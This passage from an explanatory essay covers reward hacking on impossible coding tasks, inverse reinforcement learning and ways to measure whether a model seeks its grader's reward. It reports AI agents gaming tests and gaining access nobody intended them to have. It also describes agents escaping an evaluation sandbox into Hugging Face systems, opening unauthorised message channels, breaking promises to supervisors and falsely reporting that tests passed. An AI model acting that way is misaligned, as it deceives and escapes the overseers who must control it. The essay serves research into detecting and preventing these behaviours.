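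Carefully prepared benchmarks have similar faults. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs, and found that at least 59.4% reject correct solutions.

A model learns nothing from an impossible task if every attempt fails, but it can learn to cheat if one attempt games the tests. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at a bug that it cannot fix as intended. Seven end honestly, some with an explanation of what is wrong with the task, and one passes by gaming the tests. The average score is 0.125, so training strengthens the gamed attempt with a weight of +0.875 and weakens each honest one with a weight of −0.125. This discourages even the explanations, which the developers would most like to read. On a solvable task, training would also strengthen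 honest successes, but here it strengthens only the exploit.

Developers can repair or remove impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a method for checking and repairing generated websites on which agents practise. Without this method, the internal check wrongly passed 12.4% of tasks as feasible, according to both a separate program and a review by the researchers. With it, the figure was 2.3%. Developers could also leave some impossible tasks in and reward the agent for reporting them correctly, but they would need to know which tasks are impossible. They would also need to include hard but solvable tasks, or the agent might learn to give up whenever a task is difficult.

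### What OpenAI found in its own training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks. The report also describes how the models had been behaving during training, and much of that account concerns faulty tasks.

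The models had increasingly learned to explore and exploit parts of their environment that they were not meant to use. They did this especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent searched more widely, obtained access that nobody had intended it to have, changed the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the incident, and found that the rate of this probing rose over the part of the run it examined.

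The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss any given unsolved task as any given solved one. The unsolved tasks are not all known to be impossible, and some may just be very hard. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to end up on the message board, and hard tasks leave more time for this to happen.

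OpenAI believes models learned to contact other agents in a different part of training, where they had an official tool for working together and were rewarded for cooperating. Some models kept cooperating through improvised channels on tasks where the tool was switched off. If OpenAI is right, that training had not taught the models the difference between working with other agents when given a way to and doing so whenever they could.

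These are OpenAI's findings about its own models, made with hindsight, and a rising rate within one run does not prove that faulty tasks caused the rise. But the mechanism is the same as in the worked example, and OpenAI confirms that the agents received reward for the behaviour. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that at its scale it is hard to make sure every problem has an intended solution. Its plans therefore include wider use of reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour, and thresholds for intervening during a training run.

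### A signal that rises before cheating

If agents cheat more when honest work keeps failing, the failures might change the model's internal state before it cheats. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such a change in three open models. They had each model write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going either well or badly. None involved cheating. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and subtracted the average for the good stories from the average for the bad ones. The difference is a direction they call "task badness", and they can measure how strongly the activations point that way at any moment. This measure rose when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, but not when they increased an unrelated number in the same sentence.

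They then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests, which can't be passed without changing the tests or hard-coding a result. The models were told not to edit the tests. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size during the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In runs without cheating, it rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. After the model cheated, task badness dropped to roughly the level seen on solvable tasks, but in runs without cheating it stayed high to the end.

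The signal is not a reliable warning of cheating. In 73% of the honest runs, it at some point reached the level at which cheating began in other runs. The signal's rise within a single run was more informative than its level, but relying on it still produced many errors.

To find out whether the signal contributes to cheating, the researchers subtracted some of the direction from Qwen's activations while it worked. On one task, this reduced Qwen's cheating rate from 97% to 39%. The model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting a random direction made no difference, and subtracting one for desperation reduced cheating only to 64%. The amounts subtracted were about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise before cheating, so the signal probably explains only part of what happens in an ordinary run.

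Stronger suppression stopped the cheating altogether, but for a bad reason: in 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when the output it was given showed a failure. It still succeeded every time on a solvable version of the same task, so an ordinary test of its abilities would have missed the problem.

The results were weaker or different in the other two models. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose before cheating on the contradictory tests, and subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 42% to 20%. On a second task, where the instructions left it unclear whether copying a competitor's file was allowed, subtracting it had no effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction also reduced cheating, but the signal was as high in runs where the model failed without cheating as in runs where it cheated.

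Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that if cheating ends this state and also earns reward, reinforcement learning on impossible tasks could make the state more likely to lead to cheating. They did not train any models, so this remains a conjecture. Developers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the impossible ones removed for one copy, and comparing how each behaves when a new task keeps going wrong.

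## Can the intended objective be recovered from behaviour?

During training, the CoinRun agent that ran to the right behaved just like an agent that was after the coin, so nobody watching it could have told which goal it had learned. The same difficulty arises when a system tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. If it succeeds, developers can act on their objective without having to state it, and the system can infer a reward function from their actions.

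*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function that explains a policy, or recordings of its behaviour. An inferred goal, such as a driver's preference for fast roads, can carry over to places where copying the demonstrated actions would not work. A system given the goal may also achieve it better than the demonstrator did.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the expected return, under reward function $r$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ from then on. The policy is optimal for $r$ exactly when no single departure from it would help:

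$$Q_r(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_r(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Ng and Russell used this condition in 2000 to describe every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. The inequalities are linear in $r$, so they define a region of reward functions. The region always includes the reward that is 0 everywhere, because under that reward all behaviour is equally good. Researchers call the problem ill-posed because even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't determine a single reward function.

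Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Doubling every reward doesn't change any choice, and neither does adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *representational* unidentifiability. When two reward functions both fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment, they call it *experimental* unidentifiability, because a further experiment could distinguish them.

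Most algorithms also allow for mistakes. A common assumption is that the demonstrator is *noisily rational* and chooses better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, Q^{\star}_r(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q^{\star}_r(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. Under this model, mistakes are informative, since someone who picks two actions about equally often must value them about equally. The model rules out the all-zero reward unless the demonstrator chooses at random, but many reward functions still fit.

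### A coding agent that never submits

Suppose the coding agent's task has only three states. In S0 it has no draft of a fix, in S1 it has one, and in G it has submitted the draft and the task is over. From S0 it can only write a draft. From S1 it can submit the draft or discard it and return to S0. The programmer who demonstrates the task gets a reward of 1 for submitting and 0 for every other move, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

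Now add a potential-based bonus, $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with a potential of 5 for S1 and 0 for the other states:

| Move | True reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft (S0 to S1) | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| Submit it (S1 to G) | 1 | 0 − 5 | −4 |
| Discard it (S1 to S0) | 0 | 0 − 5 | −5 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight to the goal has a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ under the true reward and $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$ under the shaped one. Writing and discarding drafts forever has a return of 0 under both. The returns match even though the shaped reward favours drafting and penalises submitting, which looks like the opposite of what the programmer wants.

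The programmer's mistakes don't show which reward the programmer has either. Under the true reward, submitting a finished draft is worth 1, and discarding it and starting again is worth 0.81. Under the shaped reward, the figures are −4 and −4.19. The difference is 0.19 both times, so a noisily rational programmer with $\beta = 10$ would submit 87% of the time under either reward. No number of recordings can distinguish between the two, a problem called partial identifiability.

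An agent that plans with $\gamma = 0.9$ will do the right thing with either reward. But suppose the developers want quicker fixes and lower the agent's discount factor to 0.5. Under the shaped reward, drafting and submitting is now worth $4.5 - 0.5 \times 4 = 2.5$, and drafting and discarding forever is worth

$$\frac{4.5 - 0.5 \times 5}{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 2.67.$$

The agent will therefore never submit anything. With the true reward it would still submit, because submitting is worth 0.5 and circling is worth 0.

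### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for cases like this. They treat a source of data as a function $f$, which takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. If two reward functions produce the same data, they belong to the same group, and the source can never tell them apart. The intended use is another function, $g$, which might return the best policy for a particular environment. The data are sufficient for that use if

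$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2),$$

so that every reward in a group gives the same result.

In the example, the programmer's choices don't distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. This ambiguity is harmless if developers use the inferred reward to plan with $\gamma = 0.9$, but harmful if they plan with $\gamma = 0.5$. Whether developers can infer a goal well enough from demonstrations therefore depends on how they will use the inferred reward.

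Skalse and colleagues worked out the groups for the most common kinds of data. These are some of their results, assuming unlimited data and a demonstrator or judge who behaves exactly as the model assumes:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a noisily rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
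| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible moves |

If developers only want an optimal policy for the environment that the data came from, almost any data source is enough. It may not be enough if the environment changes, even slightly. Suppose a deployment command succeeds half the time, and the programmer values success at 1 and failure at 0. The average value is 0.5, and the programmer decides whether to run the command based only on this average. A reward of −9 for success and 10 for failure has the same average, so it explains the programmer's decisions equally well. If someone then repairs the command so that it always succeeds, running it is worth 1 under the first reward and −9 under the second.

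Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward inferred from demonstrations could assign that action any value. The result requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. A learning algorithm may still happen to choose a sensible reward from those that fit the demonstrations, but the data don't guarantee it.

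### What comparisons add

Comparisons avoid the deployment problem, because a person can look at one successful run and one failed run and say which is better. They can also distinguish the two rewards in the drafting example, but only if the person compares fragments of attempts. Under the true reward, the fragment "submits a draft" is worth 1 and "writes a draft" is worth 0. Under the shaped reward they are worth −4 and 4.5, so the preference reverses. Comparing whole attempts that start from S0 doesn't help, because the shaping bonuses cancel. For example, an attempt with one discarded draft is worth 0.729 under both rewards.

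This advantage of fragments depends on people judging each one only by the reward earned within it. Most people would probably prefer a fragment in which the agent writes a draft to one in which it discards a draft, because the first leaves the agent better off, even though both earn 0 under the true reward. An algorithm that treats this preference as a comparison of the rewards earned will assign reward to writing drafts in itself, which is the mistake in the shaped reward.

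Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. Suppose a person always prefers fix A to fix B and fix B to fix C. This gives the order of the fixes but not how much they differ in value, so it doesn't settle whether the person would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, and makes more of them when two options are close in value, the error rates reveal the size of the differences. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. They also show that consistent comparisons may not determine the best policy when outcomes involve chance.

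Reward models for language models are trained on people's comparisons of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the data can't determine that constant. The constant does no harm in policy-gradient training, where subtracting the average score for the prompt removes it, but it would matter if developers used the scores to decide which prompts the model handles well.

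### Did the person want that, or was it a mistake?

Everything so far assumes a known link between what demonstrators want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person with two unknowns: a reward function $r$, and a *planner* $p$ that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blunders. Even an observer who knows the person's entire policy $\pi$ knows only that

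$$p(r) = \pi.$$

Any reward function can satisfy this equation, given a suitable planner. Suppose a programmer fixes most bugs but occasionally breaks the login page. The programmer may want working software and sometimes make mistakes, may have wanted every one of those results, including the broken page, or may want broken software but be very bad at breaking it. Watching the programmer in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three can predict the same behaviour in every environment.

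Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything;
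- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function negated.

Any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour also describes $\pi$, because applying the planner to the reward produces $\pi$. Such a pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. Each absurd pair consists of a description of $\pi$ plus a few extra lines of code, so its length is close to this minimum.

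A preference for simpler explanations also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Negating the reward in the sensible explanation, and adding an instruction to the planner to negate it back, gives a new planner-reward pair that predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They reason that a realistic planner must include a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to get such differences right. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the negated reward remains.

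One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages in which simple operations such as negation have short programs. The objection is of little practical help to an observer, because designing the special language requires already knowing the sensible explanation.

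When people are asked what they want, their answers are also behaviour, and an observer needs some reason to take them as honest and well informed. People's accounts of their own values can even change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

The best reply is that people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and think a few might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. One might be that an action someone regrets was probably a mistake. The standard model of noisy rationality is itself such an assumption, and it rules out the programmer who wants broken software. The theorem therefore doesn't make inverse reinforcement learning hopeless, but it does mean that somebody has to supply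 a model of the demonstrator, and that the behaviour can't confirm that model.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Suppose writing tests takes a programmer 1 unit of effort and saves 1.5 units a week later. The programmer counts any future effort, spent or saved, at half its value. Writing the tests today seems to take 1 unit and save 0.75, so the programmer skips them. Writing them next Monday seems to take 0.5 units and save 0.75, so the programmer plans to do it then. When Monday comes, the effort of writing them counts in full, and the programmer skips them again.

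An observer who assumes a constant discount factor close to 1 will conclude that the programmer values the tests at less than 1. Watching for longer only makes the observer more confident, because the error is systematic. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would stop writing tests that the programmer keeps planning to write.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when an algorithm's model of the demonstrator is wrong, a problem known as *misspecification*. Most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although a large body of research finds that both assumptions are false. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Developers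 therefore don't need a perfect model of human behaviour, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic outside very narrow domains, but they do need to know that the inference can tolerate the kinds of error in their model.

The experiments they review give mixed grounds for confidence. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce those errors. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that being wrong about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. If a programmer never uses a library because they haven't heard of it, an observer who assumes they know about it will infer that they dislike it. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the model of the demonstrator from data as a separate step, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

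### Watching the same person in a different environment

If developers do have a good model of the demonstrator, they can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by changing the environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show why this works. They assume a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, which leads to a form of noisy rationality. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the bonus. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ optimal and $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$:

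$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The behaviour determines $\pi$ but is consistent with any $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function has $nk$ unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one per state. An action may be attractive because it is rewarding or because it leads to a good state, and we can't tell which from a single policy.

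Cao and colleagues prove that observing a person's behaviour under two discount factors, or two sets of dynamics, can determine their reward function up to a constant. Changing the discount factor changes how much the future counts, and changing the dynamics changes where actions lead, but neither changes the immediate rewards. The two settings must differ enough, in a sense the paper defines precisely, and the person must have the same reward function in both.

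In the drafting example, observing the programmer under both discount factors is not enough to identify the true reward. A programmer with the true reward and $\gamma = 0.5$ would usually submit, while one with the shaped reward would more often discard the draft, so observing a programmer with $\gamma = 0.5$ rules out the shaped reward. But a reward function that gives −1.4 for writing a draft, 2 for submitting it and 1.45 for discarding it predicts the same choices as the true reward under both discount factors. This is because S0 offers only one move, so the programmer's behaviour there reveals nothing about the reward.

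Suppose the programmer can also wait in S0, with a true reward of 0. To match the programmer's choices, the surviving alternative would have to give waiting a reward of −0.05 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and −0.45 when $\gamma = 0.5$, but it can't do both. If the reward after submission is fixed at 0, then only the true reward fits both sets of choices.

Cao and colleagues show that a single task with a time limit can sometimes be enough, without a second environment, if the rewards stay the same over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. With one step left, the person's choice reflects only the immediate reward and the known final value. Earlier choices also reflect rewards further ahead, so comparing early and late choices separates the immediate reward from later ones. This works only if the person's actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

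In practice, observers have to estimate policies from limited data. If two environments differ only slightly, small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Designing experiments

An observer who can choose the agent's environments doesn't have to wait for one that helps reveal its objective. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or another square on the way, $y$, may also be rewarding, but less so. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent chooses $y$ when it can reach $y$ in 4 steps but needs at least 11 to reach $x$. This shows that $y$ is rewarding too and gives an idea of how much each square is worth.

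They then consider an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere, and whose subject always acts optimally. The experimenter finds the subject's reward for each state by a method like a knockout tournament:

1. Pair up the states, and let the subject in each pair either stay or move to the other state. The choice shows which of the two is more rewarding.
2. Pair up the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
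3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds after each choice until the subject is nearly indifferent. The odds then show where that state lies between worst and best.

Since one environment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,024 states, it takes about 10 rounds to find the best state, another 10 to find the worst, and 7 more to estimate the rewards of all the others to within 1% of the range. The method recovers everything except the units and the constant, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state.

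Real experimenters can't put a person in any environment they like, so Amin and Singh propose a rule for choosing from a limited set: always pick the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also tested how inaccurate the inferred rewards can be when behaviour is observed in only one environment. On a 10-by-10 grid whose best square was worth 10, the largest error was more than 5, even with the best of 100 random mazes.

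### Combining kinds of feedback

People convey their goals in other ways besides demonstrating a task. They compare attempts, correct them, or stop a system that is about to do damage. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed a single model for all of these, called *reward-rational choice*. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options, each of which stands for a trajectory $\psi(c)$. The person is more likely to choose options whose trajectories have higher returns:

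$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, G_r(\psi(c))},$$

where $G_r$ is the return under the person's reward function. Someone who stops the coding agent, for example, has chosen a trajectory in which it stays where it is over one in which it carries on. Someone who watches and does nothing has chosen the second. Because every kind of feedback gives a probability under the same reward function, a system can combine them by multiplying the probabilities.

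Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone, as long as each can distinguish between some rewards that the other can't. They add that most of the sources they studied leave similar kinds of ambiguity if the environment stays the same, so mixing feedback from one environment may help less than developers hope.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines which feedback to give a learner. *Machine teaching* assumes a teacher who already knows the right answer and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a learner to it. Here the answer is a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features of each state and action. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights.

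In one small grid world, with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible objectives most. A demonstration shows that one trajectory is better than all the alternatives, while a comparison involves only two. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best because they can rank any two trajectories, including poor ones that no expert would demonstrate. Larian and colleagues also prove this result for unlimited feedback, but their proof assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes and a model that ranks individual trajectories. The result doesn't remove the difficulty with A, B and C, where a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the value of a gamble.

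They also prove that unlimited feedback of every kind from one environment can leave the weights ambiguous. If two features change together in every trajectory the environment allows, no judgement about those trajectories can separate the features' weights. In CoinRun, for instance, a person could rank every possible run in the training levels without revealing whether the coin or the wall mattered.

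Their teaching method therefore chooses environments before it chooses feedback. It lists the constraints on the weights that any available environment could reveal, then repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most constraints still missing. It then picks feedback within those environments in the same way. They compared it with a teacher that spread the same amount of feedback at random, and measured how much reward the learner lost in layouts that neither teacher had used. In simple grid worlds, the learner taught by their method lost nothing, whichever kind of feedback it received. In a game with lava to avoid, it lost almost nothing. The learner given random feedback did clearly worse in both.

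The advantage didn't come from using more environments, since with demonstrations in the grid worlds the method used 4.3 on average and the random teacher used 5.2. The moments that feedback captured also mattered. In the lava game, random emergency stops were more informative than random comparisons because people stop an agent just before it enters the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

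These experiments show that a small, well-chosen set of feedback can convey a reward function, but the teacher knows the true weights and the learner knows the right features. Developers who can't state their objective would have to find such a set without that knowledge.

### Letting the learner choose where to watch

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner, instead of an all-knowing teacher, choose which environment from a fixed list an expert should demonstrate in next. This makes sense when environments are easy to change and experts are expensive, as in a driving simulator.

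The learner first tries each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then works out how much the expert's behaviour would change if some aspect of the reward changed slightly. An environment is worth another demonstration if the expert's behaviour there depends heavily on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations barely tested.

Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the worst loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. In an environment outside the list, part of the loss may remain however many demonstrations are given, because that environment may depend on an aspect of the reward that none of the listed ones test.

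In one experiment, the learner had ten randomly generated environments, some much more alike than others, and saw 100 demonstrations. The researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 environments it had never seen:

| Method | Worst loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 13.63 |
| An earlier method of choosing environments | 16.52 |
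| Each environment in turn | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 24.36 |

Inferring a reward did worse than copying the expert when the learner had only one environment to learn from. Its supposed advantage appeared only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

The benefit of active choice depends on the list of environments. When the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, active choice reduced the loss only from 3.15, the result of taking each in turn, to 2.86. When they all revealed the same information, it made no difference to the loss within the list. The largest gain came with 100 random mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the other method's result with 100.

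The learner often chose mazes that had no solution. When walls block every goal, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than any other. Impossible tasks are useful here because the learner only watches the expert, whereas a system trained on reward can learn to cheat from them.

The version without a first phase did best even though the proof doesn't cover it, so the theory is more conservative than necessary. The experiments used small worlds and an expert whose errors matched the assumed noise model. If the expert doesn't match the model, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

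### Acting without knowing the reward

If developers have no further environments to try and no more feedback to collect, most algorithms pick one reward function that fits the data and treat it as correct. In the drafting example, this could mean picking the shaped reward and never submitting anything.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be this set, and let $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ be the loss from decision $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. They choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss:

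$$x^{\star} \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathcal{L}(r,x).$$

Suppose that only the true and shaped rewards remain, and the agent must plan with $\gamma = 0.5$:

| Plan | Loss if the true reward is right | Loss if the shaped reward is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Circle forever | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Submit with probability ¾, otherwise circle | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

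If the agent has to commit to one plan, it should submit. Randomising lowers the worst-case loss a little further, which is a strange way to handle a bug fix but follows from guarding equally against both possibilities. A developer who thought the shaped reward very unlikely would do better to weigh the losses by probability. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no information about which reward is more likely.

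Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the intended use. In the example it is 0.125. Developers who can tolerate a loss of that size can go ahead without finding out which reward is right. Otherwise, they need more feedback or must accept a decision without a worst-case guarantee. The test by Skalse and colleagues would show only that the two rewards lead to different plans, not how much the difference matters.

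This approach works only if the data have already ruled out most reward functions. If an observer assumes nothing about the demonstrator's rationality, every reward function remains possible, including the exact opposite of the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, in this situation, every policy has some possible reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum loss across all policies and reward functions.

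## How can developers tell which objective a trained model has learned?

Inferring what a trained model is pursuing is the same kind of problem as inferring what a human demonstrator is pursuing. Developers have advantages with a model that they lack with a person, because they can copy it, retrain the copies, read its activations and run it thousands of times. But good behaviour in training, the most obvious evidence, is weaker evidence than it seems.

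### Two objectives with the same record

If the coding agent did exactly what its developers intended on every training task, it may have learned either to do what they want or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The second is called *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As Turner's argument implies, high reward alone doesn't make a model a reward-seeker.

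Wherever the grader rewards the right thing, the two kinds of agent act alike. Say the developers think there is a 20% chance that their agent is a reward-seeker. If either kind would pass every test, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{reward-seeker} \mid \text{clean record}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.2,$$

however long the record is. One test in which the grader and the developers want different things would be worth more. If an agent that follows the developers would do the right thing there 95% of the time, and a reward-seeker 10% of the time, a single good result lowers the 20% to about 2.6%.

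Moving the coin separated the two goals in CoinRun, but no similar change can separate the intended goal from reward-seeking. A model that seeks reward and correctly predicts the grader scores well in any training environment, so training does not penalise it.

Asking the model is not reliable either. Baines and colleagues found that models can give matching answers in chat and still act differently, and Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model chooses the users' preference because it expects graders to reward that choice. Reading the model's reasoning helps but is not enough. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

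### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To separate the two explanations, developers need a case where the grader's preference conflicts with someone else's and the model knows it. If they describe the conflict in the prompt, a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues instead use synthetic document training to make the grader's preference part of the model's background knowledge.

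They fine-tune two copies of the same model. One copy trains on documents in which OpenAI's grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users favour ordinary loops. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy sees about 20 million tokens of invented style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles. These describe what each party prefers and never how AI models respond, since otherwise the copies could simply imitate the models in the text. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the measurement is

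$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

The gap is positive when the model's choices match the grader's preferences and negative when they match users' preferences. Any general tendency to use comprehensions cancels out. For most comparisons, the researchers first convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

The second party is necessary because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early trial with only one party, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership endorsed EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose objective is to help users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. Documents in which the two parties' preferences openly conflict rule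 out this inference.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that built o3's capabilities, using three neutral questions of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. None of the checkpoints had been through safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, so a general increase in responsiveness to documents can't fully explain the growth.

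The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
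| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column. Both checkpoints broke it less often there, and the gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators.

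### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method on models whose objective they knew, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues note that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its role least well, which plausibly explains the result. The gap for a single version can therefore indicate the wrong party. Because this version had still moved towards users compared with the original, changes between versions of a model are safer evidence.

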